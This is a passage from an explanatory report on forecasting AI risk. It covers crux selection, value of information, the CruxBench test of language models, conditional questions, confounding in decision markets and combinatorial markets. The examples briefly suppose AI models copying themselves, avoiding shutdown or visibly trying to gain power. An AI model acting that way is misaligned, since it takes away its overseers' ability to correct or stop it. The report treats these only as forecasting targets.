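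The experts also found questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than questions for 2030 (on average, 5.9% of the maximum versus 0.6%). The people most worried about AI could have to wait through most of the period in which they expect the danger before they get a very informative answer.

### When two camps disagree

A question can be informative to each side of an argument without bringing them closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Forecasting Research Institute's study of this problem, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. Over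 the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%.

The researchers measure how much a crux would narrow a disagreement by its *value of discrimination*, which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect after the crux is settled. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried expert, they expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

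Some arithmetic shows why such cruxes are hard to find. Suppose a worried expert is at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 19 points, and both think a crux question has a 50% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would move them to 24% and 1.8%, and a "no" to 16% and 0.2%. The gap would be 22.2 points after a "yes" and 15.8 after a "no", so the average is still 19. The average gap in percentage points can't change as long as the two agree on how likely a "yes" is and the more worried one stays more worried whatever the answer.

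The gap between the expert's and the sceptic's forecasts can shrink on average only if they also disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose the expert thinks the crux is 80% likely, and would move to 24% after a "yes" and 4% after a "no". The sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 4.2% or 0.2%. If the real chance is halfway between their views, the gap falls from 19 points to 11.8 on average. The most useful cruxes between two camps are therefore near-term events that the camps expect to turn out differently. Jhrosenberg and colleagues found few of these, and concluded that differing expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. The camps disagreed much more about later events. The median expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

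The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The experts' best cruxes were about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had visibly tried to gain power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups, yet platforms ask about these subjects most. One of the best cruxes for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates during the project said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out, a change that has little to do with what AI can do.

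A small change in an event may even reverse its effect on a forecast. A reader of the forum summary of *Conditional Trees* by Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after AI had shut many people out of money or elections. The reader thought such a scare might make governments act. One of the researchers replied that in the project with the two camps, the worried group had said that scares in which AI killed many people would lower their estimate. The two projects asked different people different questions, so nobody can tell whether the kind of harm explains the reversal. But a question about "a serious AI incident" would mix events that worry experts with events that reassure them, and they might learn nothing from the answer.

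To make such exchanges count for more, Tetlock suggested that each camp nominate ten or twenty questions it expects to answer better than its opponents, and say in advance how much it would change its mind if the answers went the other way. A camp wins by forecasting both sets of questions more accurately. A losing pundit could still refuse to change position, but Tetlock thought this would look foolish. Famous pundits are hard to recruit because they have little to gain from a win their followers already expect.

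### Reading the value of a question from market prices

Market prices can show how far people's forecasts moved. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used this to test how well language models find cruxes. Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 Polymarket markets and removed topics such as sports and crypto, markets that ran for less than 60 days, thinly traded markets and near-duplicates, which left 293. For each market, eight models read up to ten news articles and wrote a crux that should settle within a period of at most 30 days. Another model checked whether and when each crux had settled. Dai and colleagues then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux settled with its average price in the 24 hours after.

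A market reveals only one branch of each crux. If testers do report a dangerous model, the price shows p₁ and nobody ever sees p₀. Nor does anybody see q, the chance that the crux would settle "yes". VOI for a single crux is therefore out of reach, but its average over many cruxes isn't. Dai and colleagues score a price move from p to p′ as

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)),

which is zero if the price doesn't move and grows with the size of the move. Take 100 cruxes like the testers' report. About 20 settle "yes", and each moves the price from 10 to 30 cents, which scores 0.222 bits. About 80 settle "no" and move it from 10 to 5 cents, which scores 0.024. The average is (20 × 0.222 + 80 × 0.024)/100 = 0.064 bits, exactly the VOI from before. The world supplies the missing q, because the "yes" and "no" answers turn up in the right proportions.

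This works only if the price beforehand equals the average price afterwards, as it should if traders aren't systematically wrong about what is coming. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 settled cruxes, and the two prices differed by no more than one percentage point in every price range.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per crux. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 followed with 0.014 and 0.013, and the other five scored between 0.009 and 0.012. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, because prices always move a little, and picking the largest move with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only the top three models were significantly better than random. Gemini and GPT-5.4 passed only the 5% threshold, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having tested eight models, so those two results could be luck. All eight are older models, and newer ones may do better.

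The score had a correlation of 0.90 with a general index of AI capability, but this was across only eight models, and the weakest ones also had the earliest knowledge cutoffs. Three other models then forecast each market with and without being told how a crux had settled. Knowing the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, so its cruxes helped predict the outcomes and hadn't merely coincided with price swings.

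Scoring a crux by the price move when it resolves leaves out information that traders already had. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. On 25 October French authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24 to 43 cents. Five models had asked about an arrest or a charge, and each of their cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1 had asked whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. Its crux scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when the price had already adjusted. Someone choosing questions before the arrests would have found the two cruxes almost equally useful.

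The same thing happens to the 64% of cruxes that settled "no" because nothing happened. If a year passes without an AI accident, traders grow slightly more confident in "no" each week, so the price barely moves on the last day. The absence of a disaster is some of the best evidence anyone will get about AI risk, but this method gives it almost no weight.

A vague crux can also score well because of news that its answer doesn't convey. In November 2025 the pop group NewJeans, which had been fighting its record label in court, announced its return, and the price of a market on whether it would perform again that year jumped. One model had asked whether the label would announce new group activities. Another had asked only whether the group would make a public statement about its plans. Both questions scored 0.502 bits. But the answer to the second would also have been "yes" if the group had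 announced that it was splitting up, so learning only that answer would have told a forecaster much less than the price move suggests.

The method's greatest limit for AI is that it needs a market on the ultimate question, with a price that people can trust. Extinction has no such market, for the reasons given earlier, and contracts that settle decades from now have distorted prices. The method also rates sources of questions, such as a model or a team of writers, rather than individual questions. An organiser could test several models on markets about AI companies and laws, then use the results to decide which one should draft AI questions. To choose among the drafts, the organiser would still have to ask people how each possible answer would change their forecasts.

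### Ranking and pruning a list

An official with a budget for, say, ten questions can combine these methods as follows.

1. **Write down the ultimate question, the current forecast and the decision.** If the official would propose a new licensing rule only when the risk exceeds 20%, a question that could move the forecast from 10% to either 5% or 15% has some VOI but couldn't change the decision by itself.
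2. **Collect candidates.** McCaslin and colleagues now recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two finished questions each. It is worth interviewing people on both sides of the argument, adding popular platform questions, and having a language model draft more.
3. **Ask several people for three numbers per candidate.** These are the chance of a "yes" and the forecast of the ultimate question after each answer. The third number is a check on the other two, since q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀ should equal p. When it doesn't, the person should look again.
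4. **Screen quickly, then slowly.** One-minute answers can remove the weakest candidates, but a few random ones should survive to show whether the screening works. A different group should give the final scores.
5. **Calculate VOI for each person before averaging, and show the median and the range too.** A question that one person finds very informative and seven find useless may be worth keeping, since the one person may know something. The official should just not mistake it for a consensus.
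6. **Choose the best question, then score the others again as if its answer were known.** Without this step, the list fills up with different versions of the same question.

An example shows how much step 6 can matter. The first row is the testers' report again. The second is whether a national newspaper will say that testers have made such a report. Newspapers would say this 90% of the time if testers had made one, and 2.5% of the time, by mistake, if they hadn't. The third is whether most leading laboratories will let outsiders test every new model.

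| Candidate | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Share of uncertainty removed, alone | Extra share, once the report is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' report | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% | – |
| Newspaper story | 20% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 11% | 0% |
| Outside testing | 50% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 2% | 2% |

Ranked alone, the newspaper story easily beats outside testing. But once the official knows whether the testers made the report, the story adds nothing, and outside testing is the better second choice. (The last column assumes that outside testing would change the forecast from 30% to 22% or 38% if the report had come out, and from 5% to 3% or 7% if it hadn't.)

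Questions with no value on their own can also be valuable together. In the Iowa example, learning who won Iowa leaves the chance of winning the presidency at 50%, and so does learning only whether the two results will match. Each question has a VOI of zero, but the two answers together determine who wins the presidency. An official who pruned the list one question at a time would drop both. Before discarding low-scoring questions, it helps to ask experts which *pairs* of events would change their minds. In the interviews, experts often suggested combinations themselves, such as heavy investment in AI together with little progress on safety.

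Scoring every combination is realistic only for a very short list. McCaslin and colleagues did it for four questions by asking superforecasters about 16 scenarios. If all four questions settled "yes", the average extinction forecast would be 10.7 times its current level, and if all four settled "no", it would be 0.3 times that level. For a longer list, an official has to rely on steps like the sixth.

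The list should include two kinds of question that VOI would leave out. Questions about rare but alarming events score low because the events probably won't happen, but those events would be the most likely to force a decision if they did. Somebody should watch for them, even if nobody spends much time forecasting them. Questions that settle within months also belong on the list, because they let the official check the VOI scores early. When one settles, the official can ask everybody for a new forecast of the ultimate question and compare it with the forecast they had said they would give after that result. If people who said they would move from 10% to 30% have moved only to 12%, the scores for the whole list are probably too high.

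## Asking conditional questions and reading the answers

To rank cruxes, an organiser asks each person for two forecasts of the ultimate question, one for each way the crux could resolve. With a conditional question, the organiser asks a whole market, platform or panel for the same kind of forecast. The answers can reveal things that ordinary questions can't, such as why economists disagree about AI and growth. But they are easy to misread, because a forecast of what will happen if a safety law passes is not a forecast of what the law will cause.

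### How conditional questions work

A conditional question on an exchange is a *called-off bet*. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a country has a serious AI accident by 2030, but the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money unless the country first passes a licensing law. Someone who buys at 12.5 cents gets that money back if the law doesn't pass, and either $1 or nothing if it does. The buyer can win or lose only if the law passes, so the price should settle at the probability of an accident given the law.

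A trader could build the same bet from ordinary contracts. Suppose the law has a 24% chance of passing, and there is a 3% chance that it passes and an accident follows. One contract on both events costs 3 cents, and an eighth of a contract on "no law" costs 9.5 cents. Together they pay exactly what the called-off bet pays and cost 12.5 cents, which matches the 12.5% chance (3/24) of an accident if the law passes.

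The refunds weaken the incentive to trade. A trader who knows that the price is 5 cents too low can expect a profit of only 1.2 cents, because the exchange will cancel the bet 76% of the time. The trader's money is also tied up until the bet is settled or cancelled.

Metaculus uses *conditional pairs*. A forecaster picks a yes/no "parent" question and forecasts a "child" question twice, once assuming the parent resolves "yes" and once assuming it resolves "no". Metaculus scores the forecast whose condition comes true and annuls the other. In a newer version, the child can be about a date or a quantity, so the forecaster enters two probability distributions. In August 2024, the four most informative questions that McCaslin and colleagues had found went onto Metaculus as parents, each with AI-caused extinction by 2100 as the child. Forecasters may learn within a few years which forecasts Metaculus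 has annulled, but they will wait until 2100 for scores on the others.

An expert panel can ask its members to imagine a scenario and forecast inside it. There are no bets to refund if the scenario doesn't happen, and because members are paid for their time, an unlikely scenario can receive as much attention as a likely one. But members face no penalty for careless answers about a scenario that never happens.

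### Growth with and without rapid AI progress

The fullest example of the panel method is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists they invited finished it, so they reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited.

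Participants forecast US economic growth once overall and once for each of three scenarios of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. The slow and rapid scenarios are the ones LEAP used. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. The scenarios don't specify how widely companies use AI.

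On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. These are the chances that a panel of experts will choose each scenario as the best match, so they account for the possibility that the panel chooses wrongly. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
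|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports that the extra percentage point of growth in the economists' rapid-scenario figures would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecasts. No group expected growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists' most common reason for this was that new technologies take a long time to spread. They were also much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their typical range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

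The 14% may already be out of date. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey, and the median economist put the probability of the rapid scenario at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two groups forecast nearly the same growth if progress is rapid. The gap in probabilities may only reflect differences between the groups, but forecasts of what happens within a scenario plausibly stay useful for longer than forecasts of which scenario will happen. A reader who now thinks rapid progress is 40% likely can keep the economists' 3.3% growth forecast for that scenario and weight it by 40%.

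### Checking that the answers fit together

As with cruxes, a person's conditional probabilities must average to their overall probability. The rule also holds for averages of a quantity such as growth. It doesn't hold exactly for medians, but the overall median must lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians.

As a group, the economists gave scenario forecasts that are consistent with their overall forecast. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the average probability they gave each scenario, these come to 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.47%, very close to their overall forecast of 2.5%.

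About a quarter of the public (106 of 401) gave an overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 that was outside the range of their own three conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues dropped these answers. They had first written to any expert or superforecaster whose answers looked inconsistent, explained the problem and invited a revision. They didn't do this for the public, which partly explains why so many of the public's answers were inconsistent. The revisions and exclusions hardly changed the results. For example, the economists' growth forecast if progress is rapid fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

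The ranges people give can also be inconsistent, in ways that are harder to spot. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 30% likely and that growth would then be very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. That alone contributes 0.3 × 4² = 4.8 to the variance of their overall forecast. If their overall range implies a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance is only 2.25, and no belief about the other scenarios could make these answers consistent. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave answers that were inconsistent in this way.

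A mismatch can come from a typing error or a misread question, which the person should correct. It can also mean that the person thought hard about AI only when the survey described a scenario, and not when giving the overall forecast. The conditional answers may then be the more considered ones, and the overall forecast should move towards their average. But a vivid description can also make rapid progress seem more likely than it is, so an organiser can't tell which number to trust without asking the person.

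### What the overall forecasts hide

Suppose three economists give these answers.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 7% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Ben | 50% | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Cara | 50% | 7% | 2% | 4.5% |

Ann and Ben disagree about almost everything, but their answers to an ordinary question about growth would agree, and Cara's would be two points higher. Cara disagrees with Ann only about AI, and with Ben only about economics. Evidence about next year's AI models might bring Ann's and Cara's forecasts closer, but it wouldn't bring Ben's and Cara's closer.

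Real economists' disagreements raise the same problem. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues used their conditional questions to test this. Each economist had given a low, a middle and a high figure for growth, both overall and if the rapid scenario happened. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of figures and used the two curves to work out the growth the economist implicitly expected under the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

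They then imagined picking a scenario at random, weighted by its average probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. Growth rates drawn this way have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The variance (the standard deviation squared) splits exactly into four parts.

| Why forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 vary | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is uncertain about growth even within a scenario | 78.7% |
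| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is uncertain which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

About 95% of the variation would therefore remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. Nearly all of the disagreement, as opposed to individual uncertainty, is about growth within a scenario, which contradicts Cunningham. The pattern was similar for other outcomes. For the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.2%.

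The published figures also show why the last share is so small. They imply that the economists expected growth to be about one percentage point higher on average with rapid progress than without it. Their probabilities for rapid progress typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points, which changes the growth forecast by only about 0.08 points. But within a scenario, their growth forecasts typically differed from the average by about 0.6 points.

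### How far the result depends on the scenarios

The more finely the survey's scenarios divide the possible futures, the more of the disagreement can count as disagreement about AI. With a single scenario covering every future, all of it would have counted as disagreement about economics. The survey used only three scenarios, and the analysis merged the slow and moderate ones. Any gap between the growth forecasts of an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore counts as disagreement about economic effects. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that this shifted one or two percentage points of the variance from disagreement about AI to disagreement about economic effects. After correction, disagreement within scenarios would still be much larger than disagreement about AI, but perhaps eight times as large instead of fifty.

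The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may imagine an AI that barely qualifies while another imagines one far beyond any human expert. Each scenario also combines office work, science and robotics, and two people could imagine different mixtures. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the effect was limited, because participants' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

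The dates in the scenarios and the growth questions don't match either. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the years up to the beginning of 2030, so growth in that period might hardly depend on capabilities that arrive later. The second question covers the late 2040s, by which time a world with slow AI progress up to 2030 could have caught up. Both mismatches would make the speed of AI progress look less important for growth than it is. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists who accept the same description of AI still expect very different economies, but weaker evidence that the speed of AI progress matters little to their disagreement.

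### Test results as conditions

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different kind of condition in a pilot survey published in August 2025. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The survey measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency counts as a fourfold increase. The answer would be "yes" if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

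The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The survey then asked them to suppose that tests had shown AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Forecasts changed little when participants supposed that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks, because many expected that anyway. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

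METR's conclusion that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration holds only if AI passes the test. Suppose each median is one person's belief and the superforecasters think AI has a 30% chance of passing. If a pass would raise their forecast from 8% to 18%, a failure must lower it to 3.7%, since 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% = 8%. The experts would stay near 20% either way, so a failure would leave the two groups further apart than they are now.

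The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, which can widen a gap in percentage points. If both doubled, for example, 18% and 0.5% would become 36% and 1%.

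Here too, the two groups may have had different things in mind. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. With only 18 participants, replacing one or two could also have moved the medians a lot. But in both the pilot and the survey of economists, people who accepted the same assumption about AI's progress disagreed widely about its consequences.

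### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of an action

An official might hope to use conditional questions to decide whether a safety law is worth passing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is highly dangerous, and legislators have some idea whether it is. Suppose also that the law would halve the risk of a catastrophe whether or not AI is highly dangerous.

| | High danger | Low danger |
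|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

The law has a 24% chance of passing (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). If it passes, the chance of high danger is two-thirds (0.16/0.24), so the risk of catastrophe is 3.5% (2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 0.5%). If it doesn't pass, the chance of high danger is about 5%, and the risk of catastrophe is about 1.5%.

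Forecasters who understood all of this would correctly answer 3.5% with the law and 1.5% without it. An official who took the difference as the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk. The official instead needs the risk if legislators passed the law regardless of the danger (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%) and the risk if they rejected it regardless of the danger (2.8%). The official could not detect this mistake with the averaging check, because the conditional forecasts are consistent with an overall risk of about 2%.

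The level of danger is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the condition and the outcome. One remedy is to make it part of the condition. Forecasters would then answer 5% with the law and 10% without it if danger is high, and 0.5% and 1% if danger is low, which shows the law's effect correctly. The questions need a workable definition of high danger, such as a particular test result, and the remedy fails if legislators also react to something else that the questions leave out.

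Another remedy is to ask for the effect directly. Karger and colleagues did this for six economic policies and told participants to ignore the circumstances in which each might become law. The median economist thought paying for displaced workers to retrain would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. This is the right question for an official, but nobody can score the answer, because we can observe the country's growth only with the policy or only without it.

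The same caution applies to the survey's estimate that rapid AI progress might eliminate 10 million American jobs by 2050. The economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, and the researchers multiplied the difference by the adult population. In a footnote, they warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, so the gap is not purely the effect of AI.

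### Letting markets advise on decisions

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces *decision markets* to a 1999 article of his. An organiser runs one called-off market for each option, for example one on a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive and another on its share price if it doesn't. The prices then guide the choice. Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*.

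Critics argue that these prices are confounded. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by a blogger called Anders_H, made this argument with an example about the 2016 US presidential election. The fullest recent version is *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by another pseudonymous blogger, Dynomight. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard that the chair of the board may hate the present one enough to wreck the company. If the board dismisses the executive, the rumour looks more likely to be true. The market conditional on dismissal could therefore show a lower share price, even though everybody expects the dismissal itself to help.

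Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that promising to do whatever the market favours, so that the choice depends only on the prices, does not avoid this. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and pays holders of its contract $1 if it lands heads. Holders of the other contract get their money back.

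Coin A is the better choice, but suppose traders expect to learn before the close which kind of coin B is. Someone who buys coin B at 90 cents will make 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A, and the buyer will get the 90 cents back. Coin B is therefore a bargain at any price below $1. Hanson quotes Dynomight's account of a market like this that Bolton Bailey ran. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, although everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads. Once the market had revealed the truth about coin B, the closing prices were right.

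In a second version, the distortion lasts until trading closes. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading closes and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Half the time the truth comes out first, and the buyer then gets $1 with a probability of 59% and the purchase price, x, back otherwise. The other half of the time the organiser flips coin B without anyone knowing the truth about it, so the contract is worth 59 cents. The fair price solves x = 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x) + 0.5 × 0.59, so x is about 74 cents. An organiser following the market prices would flip coin B even if coin A had a 70% chance of heads.

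A government could face the same problem if it used a market to choose between a familiar rule for auditing AI companies and an untested one whose first trial results might come out before the decision. The price of the untested rule would be too high, because traders would expect a refund if the results were bad.

Hanson accepts that the prices in these examples mislead, and puts this down to a particular order of events, in which traders set prices, new information appears, and then somebody decides. He proposes several ways to avoid it:

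- People with access to the decision-makers' information should be allowed to trade. In the example of the safety law, prices would then reflect the level of danger before the vote, and the market would show 5% against 10% or 0.5% against 1%.
- The organiser should announce the time of the decision just before making it, so that no news can arrive in between.
- If the right time is uncertain, the market should offer "wait" as an option at each step.
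- A lottery can make the decision. Passing the safety law by lot would break its link with the level of danger, and the conditional forecasts would become 1.4% and 2.8%, the numbers the official needs.

Each has a drawback. The first raises the CFTC's concerns about the misuse of confidential information. The second and third suit a company that can decide at a moment of its choosing, but a legislature debates for months and keeps learning new information as it does. A lottery works only if the decision-maker follows the result. An organiser could settle one decision in a hundred at random and count only the bets on that one, but then 99 out of 100 bets would be refunded and few people would bother to trade. No government will decide a national safety law by lottery. But a regulator that can't audit every AI company at once could choose the first ones at random and ask forecasters how many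 incidents the audited and unaudited companies will have.

Changing the payouts can't replace these measures. Dynomight proves that no payout formula makes traders bid their true beliefs as long as the market refunds bids on rejected options. Two traders may agree about how an option will turn out if the market chooses it, but disagree about how it would have turned out in cases where the market rejects it. They expect the same payouts, so they bid the same amount, even though one of them thinks the option is better than the other does.

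A commenter on Dynomight's essay argued that the inflated prices would affect only options that were going to lose. A trader whose own bid pushes coin B into first place can't assume that someone else has found something good about it, so the trader shouldn't bid more than the coin seems to be worth. This is a good reply when no more information can arrive before the decision, but it fails in the second coin example because buying at 74 cents is worthwhile even for someone who knows that coin B is already in first place.

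Hanson and Dynomight agree about the arithmetic but differ about how easily an organiser can avoid the problem. Dynomight's pessimism seems better founded for AI policy, because laws on AI usually follow from information that comes out while people are already forecasting. Dynomight still recommends more conditional markets, if readers treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to examine sceptically.

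### Few forecasters and few settled answers

Most conditional questions about AI attract few forecasters. The most popular Metaculus question about the world five years after AGI had 168, while the question about the date of the first general AI had about 1,900. Thirty-five people forecast world economic growth five years after AGI. Their median was 7.4% a year, with the middle half of the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. That median is more than double the economists' figure for US growth if progress is rapid. The gap may exist because AGI is a stronger condition than the rapid scenario, or because the 35 Metaculus users think differently from the 64 economists.

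These questions also have only one branch. Nobody on Metaculus forecasts growth for the same years if AGI hasn't arrived, so readers can't compare the two cases or run the averaging check. Adding the missing branch would take the question writer little effort, though it would double each forecaster's work.

Direct evidence on the accuracy of conditional forecasts is scarce, partly because only the branch whose condition comes true can be scored. If the economists are right about the 14%, there is an 86% chance that their 3.3% forecast can never be checked. An organiser with 100 conditional pairs whose parent questions each have a 14% chance of resolving "yes" could score only about 14 forecasts from the "yes" branches, which is too few to assess calibration well.

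The nearest evidence comes from tests mentioned earlier. Dai and colleagues' language models did better once they knew how a crux had settled, but updating after a crux settles is easier than predicting the update beforehand. Two of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters raised their extinction forecasts sharply before any crux had settled.

A better record would need many conditional pairs about AI, with parent questions whose probability is close to 50% and child questions that resolve within months. For instance, an organiser could ask whether a laboratory will release a model by March, and whether a rival will release one by June if the first laboratory does and if it does not. Such pairs would show whether people forecast well under a given condition, but not whether they understand cause and effect. If both laboratories tend to release models when new chips arrive, a forecaster could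 score very well on the pair and still be wrong about how the rival would respond to a release.

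## Making the links between AI outcomes visible

A conditional pair shows how the probability of one outcome depends on another, but even forecasts for every pair of outcomes can miss a link among three. To see all the links, an organiser needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes. Separate forecasts barely constrain this distribution. A *combinatorial market* collects it by letting people bet on any combination of events while a program keeps all the prices consistent.

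### A market that prices every combination

On an ordinary exchange, a trader who wants to bet on "an AI accident and a licensing law" must find somebody willing to take the other side of exactly that bet. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) gets round this with a program that always quotes a price, so that even a lone trader can bet. The usual version follows his *logarithmic market scoring rule* (LMSR). The program sells a contract on each joint outcome, which means four contracts for two yes/no questions. If it has sold qᵢ contracts on outcome i, that contract's price is

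pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b).

The prices always add up to $1, and buying one contract raises its price and lowers the others. Because the price rises during a purchase, the buyer pays the increase in a *cost function*, C = b ln Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b). The operator chooses b. With a larger b, each purchase moves prices less, but more of the operator's money is at risk.

Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years at 20% and the chance of a licensing law at 30%. The two events are initially priced as independent, so a contract that pays $1 if both happen costs 6 cents. A trader who thinks an accident would make a law much more likely buys 100 of these contracts. With b = $100, a formula in Pennock and Xia (2011), *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, gives the cost as 100 × ln(0.06 × e + 0.94), or $9.81. The middle column of the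 table shows the new prices.

| | Before | After buying 100 contracts on "both" | After a conditional bet instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and law | 6% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Accident only | 14% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Law only | 24% | 21.8% | 24% |
| Neither | 56% | 50.8% | 56% |
| *Accident* | 20% | 27.5% | 20% |
| *Law* | 30% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| *Law, given an accident* | 30% | 53.8% | 54% |
| *Law, given no accident* | 30% | 30% | 30% |

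The purchase raised the chance of a law given an accident, as the trader wanted. It also raised the chance of an accident from 20% to 27.5%, although the trader had learned nothing about accidents. A conditional bet, in the last column, avoids this side effect. The trader moves the chance of a law given an accident to 54%. The bet gains about $59 if both happen (100 × ln(0.54/0.30)), loses about $42 if an accident happens without a law, and breaks even if there is no accident.

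*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B. An expert on Congress can therefore bet on whether a law will pass if an accident happens, without changing the accident forecast made by people who know about accidents.

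The operator subsidises all this, but its loss is limited. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the operator's loss depends only on the first and last prices. If the outcome that happens started at price p₀ and finished at p₁, the traders together gain b ln(p₁/p₀), which is the operator's loss. When all N outcomes start at a price of 1/N, the operator can lose at most b ln N.

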